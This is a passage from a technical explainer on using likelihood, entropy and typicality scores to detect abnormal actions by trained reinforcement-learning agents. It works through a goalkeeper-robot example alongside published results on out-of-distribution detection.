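# Measuring whether a trained agent's actions are normal: likelihood scores and what they can detect

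## Policies, trajectories and off-distribution behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, to act by trial and reward. The agent observes its surroundings and picks an action, and the surroundings change. A number called the reward measures how well things went, and training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward over time. Walking robots, Go programs and many language-model agents learn at least partly in this way. After the agent is deployed, it may encounter situations that were absent from training, somebody may tamper with it, or its performance may decline without any obvious fault.

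In one family of tests, the tester computes how probable an agent's recorded actions are under a probability model of normal behaviour, and treats improbable actions as grounds for suspicion. It is hard to know what this probability lets one infer about the agent, partly because the word "abnormal" covers several things that often, but not always, occur together.

### A goalkeeper and its policy

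A hypothetical example is a goalkeeper robot trained against a fixed set of ten kickers. *Humanoid Goalkeeper* (Ren, Long and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar real system, a human-shaped robot trained in simulation and then tested on real balls. The simulation had no kickers and launched balls at random points of the goal. At every step the robot receives the ball's position and readings from its own body. In the standard tests, it has between half a second and a second before the ball arrives.

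The policy is the rule that turns what the robot receives into what it does. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes a loop: the agent passes its internal state to the policy, the policy returns an action, the environment sends back an observation, and the agent uses it to update its internal state. The rule is usually a neural network, and it usually gives a probability for each action, written π(a | s) for action a in situation s. The robot then draws an action at random according to these probabilities. In a toy example, a goalkeeper facing a penalty might dive left with probability 0.5, stay put with 0.25 and dive right with 0.25. Real joints need continuous commands, so in the simulated penalty shootout from *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki et al., 2017), the policy gives a bell curve for each joint, and each command is drawn from that curve.

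A keeper trained against only ten kickers learns from a narrow range of opponents. Bansal and colleagues found that kickers who always met the ball in the same place learned a kick that only worked from there, and that long training against one opponent produced policies that beat that type of opponent but did badly against others. A common remedy is self-play, which *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. In a shootout, the kicker and keeper have different jobs and separate networks, so each trains against old versions of the other. Bansal and colleagues chose those old versions at random, because when both sides always met the latest opponent, one pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. Self-play gives the keeper many more kickers to learn from, but they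 all come from the same training process. An adversarial policy, which is an opponent trained only to beat this one keeper, may be unlike any of them.

When training ends, the engineers freeze the policy so that its parameters no longer change. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) note in *Adversarial Policies* that this is standard practice where safety matters, since retraining after validation could introduce new faults. Freezing fixes the function from situations to action probabilities, but the robot still draws its actions at random, and in a new situation it may do something nobody has seen it do. So if the robot's behaviour changes while its policy is frozen, the cause must be its inputs, chance in the drawing of actions, or the machinery that turns commands into movement, unless somebody has changed the parameters.

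### The probability of a trajectory

A trajectory is the full sequence of states, observations and actions in one episode, here one shot at goal. If for the moment the keeper can observe the whole state, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write its probability as

$$p_\pi(\tau) = d_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{H} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

The starting-state term d₀ gives the probability of the initial kicker, ball position and robot stance before anyone moves. The policy terms π, one for each action, give the probability that the keeper chooses that action. The transition terms T describe the environment and give the probability of each next state after the keeper acts.

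Suppose that in a one-step toy episode this kicker turns up one time in ten, the keeper dives left with probability 0.5, and a left dive against this kicker makes the save with probability 0.8. The probability of the whole episode is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04. Real episodes have hundreds of steps, which makes the product extremely small, so people usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, here −2.30 − 0.69 − 0.22 = −3.22. A likelihood score for actions uses only the keeper's term, −0.69.

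The kickers are part of the environment, so d₀ and T describe their behaviour. Gleave and colleagues treat the agent under attack the same way. Once it is frozen, they fold its policy into the transitions, which turns a two-player game into a one-player problem for the attacker. In the goalkeeper's case, a new and better kicker changes d₀ and T but leaves the function π unchanged, so the keeper can concede every shot while each action it takes has an ordinary probability for the situation it was in. Tampering with the keeper's network changes only π.

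The factors still affect one another over time, because each action helps to determine the next state. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, a set of tests for detectors of abnormal conditions, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) point to this as the difference from image classification, where the classifier doesn't influence its own inputs. If the robot dives slightly oddly, it lands in a slightly odd position, and its next decision starts from there.

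The policy often receives only part of the state, in which case its terms depend on the observations so far. Ren's robot, for example, takes in a short history of ball positions because a single position doesn't show where the ball is heading. The log also normally records the command, which may differ from the movement. One of the faults in OOD-RL-Bench is a stuck actuator on a simulated lunar lander. The policy keeps issuing commands and the log keeps recording them, but the lander fires whichever engine got stuck.

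### Four things that "abnormal" can mean

A situation is off-distribution if it is rare or absent in the agent's training data. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, separate changes to what the agent observes, such as a smudge on a camera lens, from changes to how the environment works, such as different gravity. For a goalkeeper, an unfamiliar kind of shot is enough to make a situation off-distribution. In the robot-dog football of *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams* (2025), an attacker learned after three rounds of training to bounce the ball off the wall into the goal. A goalkeeper trained against ten kickers that all shot straight would have no such shot in its data. A situation can also be off-distribution when each observation is familiar on its own. If the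 goalkeeper receives the ball's position ten steps late, it has seen every position many times in training, but not with that delay.

An agent can be in an unfamiliar situation, act oddly, have odd internal activations (the numbers that the network's units take while it computes) or fail at its task. Each of these can happen without the other three, though people easily infer one from another.

An unfamiliar situation doesn't always change an agent's actions or their outcome. Suppose a spring-loaded machine, which no keeper has ever faced, kicks the ball along an ordinary path. Ren's robot receives the ball's position and nothing about the kicker, so its network computes exactly what it would for a familiar shot, and the robot makes its usual dive and save. The situation is arguably not unfamiliar to the robot, so "unfamiliar" has to be defined relative to either the world as an observer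 would describe it or the policy's inputs.

Experiments provide less pure cases, because the inputs also change. Gleave and colleagues tested trained simulated robots against opponents that moved at random or lay lifeless, as no sensible training partner would. These opponents won less than 1% of the time in sumo and in a blocking game. They won 30 to 50% of shootouts, but there the strange opponent was the goalkeeper, the reverse of the example here, and a goalkeeper that does nothing still wins whenever the kicker misses. Bansal and colleagues applied simulated gusts to a sumo robot that had never encountered wind. At the weakest force, it stayed up for an average of 372 steps out of a possible 500, compared with 179 for a robot trained only to walk. At the strongest, the averages were 123 and 95. Unfamiliar conditions need not make an agent fail, though they can if they are extreme enough.

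Unusual actions on their own are the easiest to produce, because a stochastic policy produces them by design. If the policy gives the robot keeper a one-in-fifty chance of standing still against a certain shot, it will stand still for about one such shot in fifty. The situation is familiar, and the activations are also the usual ones because the network computes the probabilities before the action is drawn. The keeper may still block the shot if the ball hits it.

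A network's activations can be unusual even when its behaviour is normal. If the units in one hidden layer are reordered along with their connections, every action probability stays exactly the same, and so do the games and results, but a monitor fitted to the old activations will score the new ones as very unusual. A less artificial example comes from Gleave and colleagues, who fitted a density model to a sumo robot's activations while it played one normal opponent. Its activations against other normal opponents, which were competent but came from different training runs, were as improbable under the model as its activations against an opponent that flailed at random. Some of this surely reflects the narrowness of a reference built on a single opponent, but the monitor would still have caused a false alarm over an ordinary bout.

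A poor result does not by itself show that an agent is behaving abnormally. Ren's goalkeeping robot stopped 80.9% of simulated shots under default conditions, so about one in five went in, and those shots were not unusual as a group. A policy's normal behaviour can also be poor. For example, the same robot reacts to any ball in its field of view, including one that is going wide.

In practice the four tend to occur together, which is why people monitor one as a sign of another. When Ren and colleagues widened the area to defend from 1.5 to 2 metres on each side, the share of saves fell to 63.9%, and with faster shots it fell to about 64%. But these are only correlations, and any inference from actions to one of the other three depends on them.

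### Surprise, entropy and divergence

These tests use three quantities, and the toy keeper, with its probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, can illustrate all three.

The log-probability of a left dive is ln 0.5 = −0.69, and that of each of the other two choices is ln 0.25 = −1.39. The surprise of an action is its log-probability with the sign flipped. It is zero when the action is certain and grows as the action becomes less likely.

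Entropy is the average surprise when the actions come from the same distribution used to calculate the surprise. For the toy keeper it is 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.5 × 1.39 = 1.04 nats, where a nat is the unit for natural logarithms. A keeper that chose evenly among the three actions would have the largest possible entropy, ln 3 = 1.10 nats, and a keeper that always dived left would have zero. For comparison, a fair coin has an entropy of ln 2 = 0.69 nats.

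KL divergence measures the cost of having the wrong model. Say the keeper has changed and now dives left with probability 0.9 and takes each other option with 0.05, while an observer still goes by the old probabilities. The observer's average surprise is 0.9 × 0.69 + 0.1 × 1.39 = 0.76 nats. Somebody who knew the new probabilities would have an average surprise of only 0.39, the new keeper's entropy. The difference, 0.37, is the KL divergence of the new behaviour from the old. In general, for behaviour Q and model P,

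$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_a Q(a)\,\ln\frac{Q(a)}{P(a)}.$$

It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are equal. Swapping the distributions can change its value, so it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. With the old keeper playing and the new probabilities as the model, it is 0.51. It is infinite if the agent ever does something that the model gives probability zero.

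When joint commands are continuous, the policy assigns them probability densities instead of probabilities. A density can exceed 1, so a log-density can be positive and an entropy can be negative (a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 has an entropy of about −0.88 nats). Changing the units of the command shifts both values but not the KL divergence, so a log-density or entropy of zero has no special meaning.

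### How good is a detector?

Researchers often evaluate a detector by its AUROC, which is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen abnormal case a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting as one half (*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, 2026). Guessing gives 0.5, and a detector that orders every pair correctly gets 1.

The false-positive rate is the share of normal cases that the detector flags, and it depends on the threshold the operator sets. Nasvytis and colleagues chose their threshold by aiming for false alarms in 1% of episodes without an anomaly.

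The best of eight detectors in OOD-RL-Bench reached an AUROC of 0.999 on noisy sensor readings but only about 0.70 on delayed ones. Both figures also depend on which normal cases are used for comparison. Many scores drift during an episode even when nothing is wrong, so a test that compares the late, abnormal part of a run with its early, normal part will pick up the passage of time. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) reports that eight of fifteen detectors tested this way found a change in completely clean runs. In the same researchers' earlier benchmark, one detector scored 0.90 on this kind of comparison but 0.54 against clean runs at the same moment. The goalkeeper would be especially prone to this problem. Its training episodes last three seconds, the ball is in the air for a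 fraction of that, and then the robot holds its pose, so comparing late with early behaviour would mostly distinguish standing still from diving.

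## Scoring how likely an action sequence is

A reference model q gives every action a probability in every situation. Suppose a log contains T actions, a₁ to a_T, and whatever the agent had received before each of them, s₁ to s_T. The log-likelihood score is the average log-probability of those actions:

$$L=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln q(a_t\mid s_t).$$

A higher score means the actions were more expected. Much of the literature flips the sign and calls the result a loss or an anomaly score, in which case a higher value is more suspicious.

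### From a product to an average

As with whole trajectories, the product of the action probabilities soon becomes too small to handle, so the score uses logarithms. If every action has probability one half, a standard 64-bit number rounds the product to zero after 1,075 steps. The product also shrinks with length, which makes sequences of different lengths hard to compare. Ten actions with probability 0.1 each have a product of 10⁻¹⁰, while a hundred actions with probability 0.7 each have a product of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, even though each action in the longer sequence is much more likely. Dividing the sum of the logarithms by the number of actions, T, makes the scores comparable. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2016), in *LSTM-Based System-Call Language Modeling and Robust Ensemble Method*, did this for system calls, the requests a running program makes to the operating system. Their network predicted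 each call from the earlier ones, and they flagged a sequence if its average negative log-probability exceeded a threshold.

One can also average the probabilities themselves instead of their logarithms. *System Misuse Detection via Informed Behavior Clustering and Modeling* (Adilova, Natious and colleagues, 2019) tried both averages on about 15,000 user sessions from an administrative login portal. With no recorded attacks available, it compared real sessions with sequences of random actions. Both averages differed between the two, and the gap was more pronounced for average probability. But a completely random session is an easy case, and average probability can hide a single unlikely action. A session with nine actions of probability 0.9 and one of probability 0.0001 has an average probability of 0.81, the same as a session in which all ten actions have probability 0.81. The average log-probabilities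 are −1.02 and −0.21. Averaging the logarithms therefore seems better for a portal where an attack could consist of deleting one account. It also keeps the link to the probability of the whole sequence, which the theory below requires.

The drawback is that a single unlikely action can give a whole session a very low score. If q assigns zero probability to an action the agent takes, the score is minus infinity, so in practice people set a minimum probability for each action.

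### Why the raw score is hard to read

If the agent draws its actions from a distribution p, the log-likelihood score has the mean

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}[\ln q(a)] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)-H(p),$$

where H is the entropy. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, point out how much trouble the second term causes. When behaviour is perfectly normal, p equals q and the KL divergence is zero, so the average score is minus the entropy of q. An agent in an open situation, where several actions are reasonable, scores low although nothing is wrong.

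The toy goalkeeper, with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, has an average log-probability of −1.04 per step. In a situation with one obvious action, where q is (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), a normal agent averages −0.11. If an agent in that situation takes one of the two rare actions in a tenth of its steps, five times the normal rate, it averages −0.48. A threshold of −0.8 would therefore flag the normal goalkeeper and miss the agent that has changed.

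Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem wrote about images, where this effect may explain a well-known puzzle. Networks trained to model CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, give higher likelihoods to SVHN, a set of pictures of house numbers, than to CIFAR-10 itself. House numbers are simpler and presumably have lower entropy. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, added random noise to the house numbers to raise their entropy, and the likelihood test, which had failed before, reached an AUROC near 1. The noise probably also makes the pictures less like photographs, so the experiment does not cleanly separate the effect of entropy from that of KL divergence. Still, it would be unwise to treat a raw likelihood as a measure of normality.

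### The centred score

The remedy is to add back the entropy of q at each step:

$$C=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\ln q(a_t\mid s_t)+H_t\right],\qquad H_t=-\sum_a q(a\mid s_t)\ln q(a\mid s_t).$$

Suppose the agent draws its action from q. Given the situation s_t, the expected value of ln q(a_t | s_t) is Σ q(a | s_t) ln q(a | s_t), which is −H_t by definition, so adding H_t gives zero. This holds in every situation the agent can reach, so the average C also has mean zero. Adding a single constant for the whole episode instead of H_t would work less well, because an agent that happened to reach high-entropy situations would still score low.

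For continuous commands, log-densities replace log-probabilities and an integral replaces the sum. The command's units don't affect the score because their effects on its two terms cancel. If q is an independent normal distribution for each of d joints, each step contributes ½(d − r²) to the score, where r is the command's distance from the mean in standard deviations.

Suppose q is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) at every step, which gives an entropy of 0.80 nats. The three actions contribute +0.45, −0.81 and −1.50 to the centred score, which average to zero when weighted by the actions' probabilities. The standard deviation of one log-probability is 0.70. An agent that chooses uniformly at random has an average raw score of −1.42, so its average centred score is −0.62.

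After a single action, a value of −0.62 is very weak evidence of abnormal behaviour. It is less than one standard deviation below zero, and even the rarest action occurs one time in ten under normal behaviour. But the standard error of an average of T independent terms is 0.70/√T. After 100 actions it is 0.070, so an average of −0.62 is almost nine standard errors below zero. Chebyshev's inequality, which assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, limits the chance of so large a deviation under normal behaviour to about 1.3%, and the bell-curve approximation puts it very close to zero.

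Averaging over a long sequence can also hide short lapses. If the agent acts at random for only ten steps out of a thousand, the expected average drops by 0.006, well below the standard error of 0.022. Over just those ten steps, the expected drop is 2.8 standard errors. Detecting short lapses therefore requires short windows, although the score for each window is noisier.

### When successive actions are correlated

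The figure of nine standard errors assumed independent actions, but a real agent's actions usually depend on its earlier ones. A robot that has begun a dive, for example, continues it. This dependence does not by itself invalidate the calculation. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2024) proves that the centred terms are uncorrelated if q conditions on the whole past and the agent draws from q. The probabilities then already account for whatever the past makes predictable, so only the unpredictable part of each new draw remains. The same holds when the tester scores a frozen, memoryless policy against the policy's own probabilities, as long as the policy makes a fresh random draw at each step.

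The score can mislead when q leaves out something that the agent's choices depend on. Suppose a healthy agent picks an action with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and then holds it for ten steps, while q uses only the overall action frequencies. A hundred steps then contain only ten choices, so the standard error is 0.22 instead of 0.070, and a score of −0.62 is 2.8 standard errors from zero. A tester who still used 0.070 would raise many false alarms. To avoid this, the tester can give q the previous action as an input or measure the spread of the score across whole normal episodes.

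Correlation between a model's prediction errors can also help reveal abnormal behaviour. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) predict each value from the earlier ones, subtract the prediction from the actual value, and test whether the differences are correlated. Such a test could catch an agent that repeats a fixed cycle containing the first action seven times, the second twice and the third once, even though every complete cycle has a centred score of exactly zero under the three-action reference.

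### The most probable sequence is not a typical one

The most probable sequence of 100 actions under the three-action reference q is the first action repeated 100 times. Its probability is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. A particular sequence with 70 first, 20 second and 10 third actions is about 10¹⁹ times less probable, but there are about 9 × 10³² sequences with those counts. An agent that follows q will almost always produce a sequence with roughly the expected counts.

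In information theory, the typical set contains the sequences whose average surprise is within a small margin ε of the entropy. For a fixed q, these are the sequences whose centred score is within ε of zero. As T grows, the probability that a sequence drawn from q is in the set approaches one. The unbroken run of first actions has a centred score of +0.45, more than six standard errors above zero, so it falls outside the set. The same happens with continuous commands. A robot with 20 joints that always sends the mean command, which is the most probable one, scores +10 at every step, while the standard deviation for one normal step is only 3.2.

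A low-likelihood test flags only scores far below zero, while a typicality test flags scores far from zero in either direction, so it also catches an agent whose actions are too predictable. Mudireddy and colleagues found both kinds of departure in text scored with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model. The model's own output stayed within two standard deviations of the expected value, but a magazine article was several standard deviations too improbable and a passage from *Alice in Wonderland* was several too probable. They attributed the passage's high probability to memorisation. The model gave the passage's next token a probability of about 99% on average, but they note that text drawn at random from the model would still be expected to stray from the book after about 100 tokens.

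Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, built a two-sided test for the image puzzle. They set its threshold by repeatedly sampling batches of normal images held out of training. With a network trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number pictures and every batch of ten, with about 1% false alarms. With a network trained on celebrity photographs, it could not detect CIFAR-10 pictures at all, because the likelihoods of the CIFAR-10 pictures and the celebrity photographs peaked at nearly the same value.

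Neither test is better in every case. Wang and colleagues compared them on a network trained on CIFAR-10. With house numbers as the outliers, the one-sided test had an AUROC of 0.16, far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing, while the two-sided test had 0.69. With celebrity faces, the one-sided test did better, with 0.88 against 0.77. When the abnormal cases really are improbable, a two-sided test wastes some of the alarms it is allowed on unusually probable cases.

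Both miss some changes. For example, an agent that never takes the second action, and takes the first 77% of the time and the third 23%, has an average centred score of zero under the three-action reference q. Its KL divergence from q is 0.26, but its entropy is 0.26 lower than q's, so the two cancel. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that practically any test statistic computed from a single sample does no better than guessing on some alternative distributions.

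They also object that the typical set is itself an arbitrary choice. Sampling from a distribution of animal and vehicle pictures would never produce a house number, they argue, so a perfect model would give pictures of house numbers zero probability, and the high likelihoods must come from errors in the fitted models. This argument is plausible for images but carries over poorly to actions, because a randomised policy usually gives every action some probability. If an agent repeats its most likely action a hundred times, even a perfect q would give the sequence a high likelihood.

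### Where the reference model comes from

The simplest source of action probabilities is the agent's own network. A stochastic policy already computes them, and training often uses them. For example, proximal policy optimization, a common training algorithm, divides an action's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one (*NFPO*, a 2026 paper on training robots). With a frozen policy, the tester has nothing to fit and only needs to check that the agent really draws its actions from these probabilities. The robot with 20 joints shows what happens if the engineers have switched the randomness off. In a milder case, from *Normalizing Flows are Capable Models for Bi-manual Visuomotor Policy* (Li, Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues, 2025), a two-armed robot generates 128 candidate action sequences and carries out the most probable, so its healthy behaviour will tend to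 score above zero against its own network.

When only a log of behaviour is available, the tester has to fit q to it. Behaviour cloning does this by training a model to predict the recorded actions. Ghugare and Eysenbach (2025), in *Normalizing Flows are Capable Models for Continuous Control*, write it as choosing the parameters θ that maximise the average of ln π_θ(a | s) over the recorded pairs of situation and action. This objective is the log-likelihood score computed on normal data. With enough data, maximising it amounts to minimising the KL divergence of normal behaviour from the model.

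For a handful of discrete actions, a network that outputs one probability per action is enough. Continuous commands require choosing a type of distribution, and a single bell curve often fits poorly. If a goalkeeper dives to −1 or +1 equally often, with a spread of 0.1 around each, the best-fitting bell curve peaks at 0. Standing still then scores about half a nat higher than a real dive, even though this goalkeeper never stands still.

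A mixture model adds several weighted bell curves, called components. Two components would place one peak on each dive and leave almost no density between them. The tester must choose the number of components, and a component can shrink onto a single recorded action, giving that action an extremely high density.

Normalizing flows are more flexible. A flow is an invertible function f, with learned parameters, that turns an action into a point z of the same dimension, in such a way that normal actions end up distributed like a standard bell curve p₀. The density of an action is then

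$$q(a\mid s)=p_0\big(f(a;s)\big)\left|\det\frac{\partial f(a;s)}{\partial a}\right|.$$

The determinant corrects for stretching. If f doubles all distances in one dimension, the actions are twice as dense as their images. To make the determinant easy to compute, Ghugare and Eysenbach split the action vector in two, and shift and rescale one half by amounts that a network computes from the other half and the situation. In *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (2025), Wenger, Eberhard and Ebel fitted a flow to the simulated normal motions of a robot swarm. Diffusion models, which are popular for robot control, can represent equally complicated behaviour, but computing their exact likelihoods requires solving a differential equation. Mixtures and flows generally have no simple formula for the entropy, so the tester estimates H_t by drawing actions from q and averaging their surprise.

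### How a poor fit looks like abnormal behaviour

The score measures the distance between the agent and the model, so a low score may come from an error in the model. Suppose normal behaviour is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the fitted q is overconfident, with (0.85, 0.1, 0.05). An agent behaving normally then has an average centred score of −0.36. After 100 actions, that is about four standard errors below zero, with the standard error computed from q. This kind of overconfidence is expected in a large network trained on few episodes.

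Any misfit in the model lowers the average raw score of normal behaviour by exactly the KL divergence. The centred score can rise or fall, because the tester adds back the model's entropy, which is also wrong. With a model that is too flat, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the healthy agent's centred score averages +0.14. Taking the baseline from recorded normal behaviour is safer than using the model's entropy. Nalisnick and colleagues found that their test worked markedly better when they estimated the entropy from the training data instead of from samples generated by the model. Fresh normal data are safer still for setting the threshold, because an overfitted model scores its training data too highly.

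A corrected baseline removes the error on average, but not where there was little data. In the login portal, 98% of sessions had fewer than 91 actions. Adilova and colleagues found that the average probability of the next action was fairly stable for the first 100 actions of a session, then fell and varied much more, even though these long sessions were otherwise ordinary. They also fitted separate models to 13 groups of sessions, ranging from 177 sessions to about 3,500, and the models with more data gave higher normality scores. A monitor with one threshold for all 13 groups would tend to flag users in the small groups more often.

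Kim and colleagues describe the same difficulty for system calls, where no practical amount of recording covers everything a healthy machine might do. They trained three networks of different sizes on their main training set of 833 normal traces and combined the scores, reasoning that each network captures slightly different normal patterns. Combining models helps reduce errors specific to one model, but it cannot supply normal behaviour that is missing from the recordings.

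## Which behaviour to compare with: the agent's own or others'

Even a perfectly fitted reference model describes a particular agent or group of agents, and the tester has to choose which. For the goalkeeper robot, there are four main options. The tester can read the action probabilities directly from the keeper's current policy. A score far from zero then suggests that the recorded actions did not come from this network responding to these inputs. A model fitted to recordings of the keeper against ordinary kickers tests whether the keeper still acts as it did then. A model of one other keeper lets the tester check whether that keeper produced the log, for instance after a suspected swap. A model fitted to a population of keepers shows whether a typical keeper would have acted this way.

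Comparing an agent with its own behaviour and comparing it with others' can give different results for the same log. Suppose that, when the ball comes straight at them, three keepers out of four dive left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, and the fourth does the opposite. A model of the group gives a left dive a probability of 0.7. Under this model, the average centred score is +0.17 for each of the three and −0.51 for the fourth, although every keeper is acting as it always has. Each keeper averages zero when scored against its own policy. More data would not bring the fourth keeper's score under the group model closer to zero, because that model already describes the group correctly.

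### A frozen policy looks normal to itself

The current policy looks like the safest choice, since the tester has nothing to fit and so no misfit to worry about. But the centred score under this reference cannot reveal an opponent's manipulation, and the proof is short. Let h_t stand for everything that happened up to the moment of the agent's action at step t, including every move the opponent has made. A fresh draw from the reference model has an average centred score of zero, and here the agent draws from π(· | s_t), which is the reference model, so

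$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \pi(a_t\mid s_t)+H_t \,\big|\, h_t\big]=0,$$

where H_t is now the entropy of the policy itself at s_t. The equation holds for every history, and the opponent can only change how often each history occurs. An average of zeros is zero, however one weights them. Over any fixed number of steps, the expected centred score is therefore zero, whether the keeper is saving every shot or conceding every shot.

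This result depends on three conditions. First, the draw must be fresh, because an opponent that could predict the robot's random numbers could shoot when the keeper was about to do something improbable. Second, the number of steps must not depend on the actions. If the toy keeper's episode ends after a left dive and otherwise lasts one more step, the episode scores average +0.09, although the sum over the steps still averages zero. (Dividing the total over many episodes by the total number of steps removes this bias.) Third, the tester must score the actions on the inputs that the agent received. If somebody alters the agent's camera image and the tester uses a clean image from another camera, the score can change.

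An opponent can also change the spread of the score. The standard deviation of one centred term is 0.35 when the toy keeper's probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and 0.64 when they are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. But the spread at each step depends only on the situation, so a tester who measures it is monitoring which situations arise.

The formula for the probability of a trajectory leads to the same place. Write d₀ and T for the starting states and transitions with normal opponents, and d₀′ and T′ for those with a manipulating opponent. Dividing one trajectory probability by the other gives

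$$\frac{p'(\tau)}{p(\tau)}=\frac{d_0'(s_0)}{d_0(s_0)}\prod_{t}\frac{T'(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}.$$

The policy terms are the same in the numerator and denominator, so they cancel. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test with the same false-positive rate detects more manipulation than a threshold on this ratio. All the evidence is therefore in the states and in how they follow from the actions. Suppose a left dive fails with probability 0.2 against normal kickers and 0.8 against a new one. Each failed left dive is then four times as probable with the new kicker, and ten in a row are about a million times as probable. The keeper dives left with probability 0.5 against either kicker, so that probability cancels.

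Some deployed agents always send the policy's mean command instead of sampling one. Such an agent has a constant centred score, like the 20-joint robot that scored +10 at every step, and its raw score depends only on the policy's standard deviations. The commands add no information to either score because they can be computed in advance from the network and its inputs.

### What the policy's own probabilities can reveal

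The proof assumes that the actions come from π. The score is useful when the actions may come from something else, because somebody has altered the network's weights, overridden some of its actions or replaced it with another model, as a company selling access to a language model could do. The tester then needs a trusted copy of the original network to compute the score, since an altered network's actions also score as normal when the altered network is used to score them.

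If the agent now draws from a different distribution p, its average centred score in that situation is H(π) − H(p) − D_KL(p‖π), which is usually not zero. For example, if tampering changes the toy keeper's probabilities to 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, its average score under the old policy is +0.28, which is eight standard errors above zero after 100 actions. Occasional interference is much harder to detect. If somebody replaces a random tenth of the keeper's actions with standing still, the average is only −0.035, which takes about 900 actions to reach three standard errors. A single override at a decisive moment would almost certainly go unnoticed. An override that acts after the log has recorded the command, like the stuck actuator on the lunar lander, affects the score only through the situations it leads to.

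If an agent always sends its mean command, a tester can easily check whether a command is the agent's own by recomputing the mean. Any command that differs from the mean by more than a rounding error did not come from the agent.

### Does a policy become less certain in unfamiliar situations?

The proof does not apply to the raw score. When the agent follows its own policy, the average score is the negative of the policy's entropy, so it shifts if an opponent leads the agent into situations where that entropy is higher or lower. The tester can also compute the entropy directly, without using the actions. Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) proposed this as a detector, called PEOC, in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*. They reasoned that training lowers a policy's entropy in the situations it covers, so high entropy should mark the situations it did not cover.

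They tested the idea on CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right. They trained 40 policies, each on only four levels for 2.5 million steps, and kept the eight that reached the maximum score. The detector then had to distinguish about 10,000 game images of the four training levels from about 10,000 images of newly generated levels.

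With the final policy, the median AUROC over the eight repetitions was 0.63, with a range of 0.52 to 0.76. Three detectors fitted to the images alone, without using the policy, had medians of 0.65, 0.65 and 0.69. The best median, 0.74, came from the policy saved after the first of 150 training updates.

That last number is hard to reconcile with the reasoning behind the method. After one update, a policy has had almost no training to make it favour particular actions, so its entropy probably reflected some visual difference between the levels. Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that the network's early layers first learn general features of the images and later specialise in what matters for reward. They also point out that a policy may generalise well to new levels, in which case its entropy need not rise there. The final policy is the one that would be deployed, and its entropy did worse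 than all three rival detectors.

Later results are mixed. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) studied agents that act on the predictions of a learned model of their environment. The entropy of their policies hardly varied with how novel a situation was, and the paper concludes that the policy alone may not be able to show that something new has happened. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) was more positive. It let an agent trained on CoinRun ask for help in a changed version of the game whenever its action probabilities suggested uncertainty. The signals included the entropy, the probability of the most likely action, and the probability of the sampled action, which amounts to a raw log-likelihood score for a single step. The agent did better with each signal than with no help. But asking for help at random moments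 would presumably also improve the results, so comparing with no help is a weak test of the signals.

Other measures of uncertainty can do far better than entropy did on CoinRun, though not reliably. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, changed the physics of two simple balancing tasks. They measured uncertainty either by how much several trained networks disagreed, or by how much a single network's output varied when they switched off random parts of it. When they quadrupled the length of a pole balanced on a cart, disagreement between networks reached an AUROC of 0.993. On a swinging pendulum, it never exceeded 0.62, and the best method reached 0.73. These figures are the best over many altered versions of each task, so typical performance was lower.

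Entropy is unreliable for several reasons. *XQCfD* (2026), which presents a method for training agents starting from demonstrations, calls a network's predictions outside its data "undefined", so they may not become more even there. Its method builds the network so that its action probabilities return to uniform away from the demonstrations. Entropy also depends on how many actions are available. In a text-based set of household tasks, *STAPO* (2026) found high entropy in situations with many permitted actions, where the language-model agent was doing nothing wrong, and low entropy in situations with few, even when its decision was poor. It corrects for this by comparing the entropy with the usual value for the same situation. This works for situations that recur, but a truly new situation has no usual value. Many robot policies have the same standard deviations in every situation, so their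 entropy doesn't vary between situations.

### References that leave out the observations

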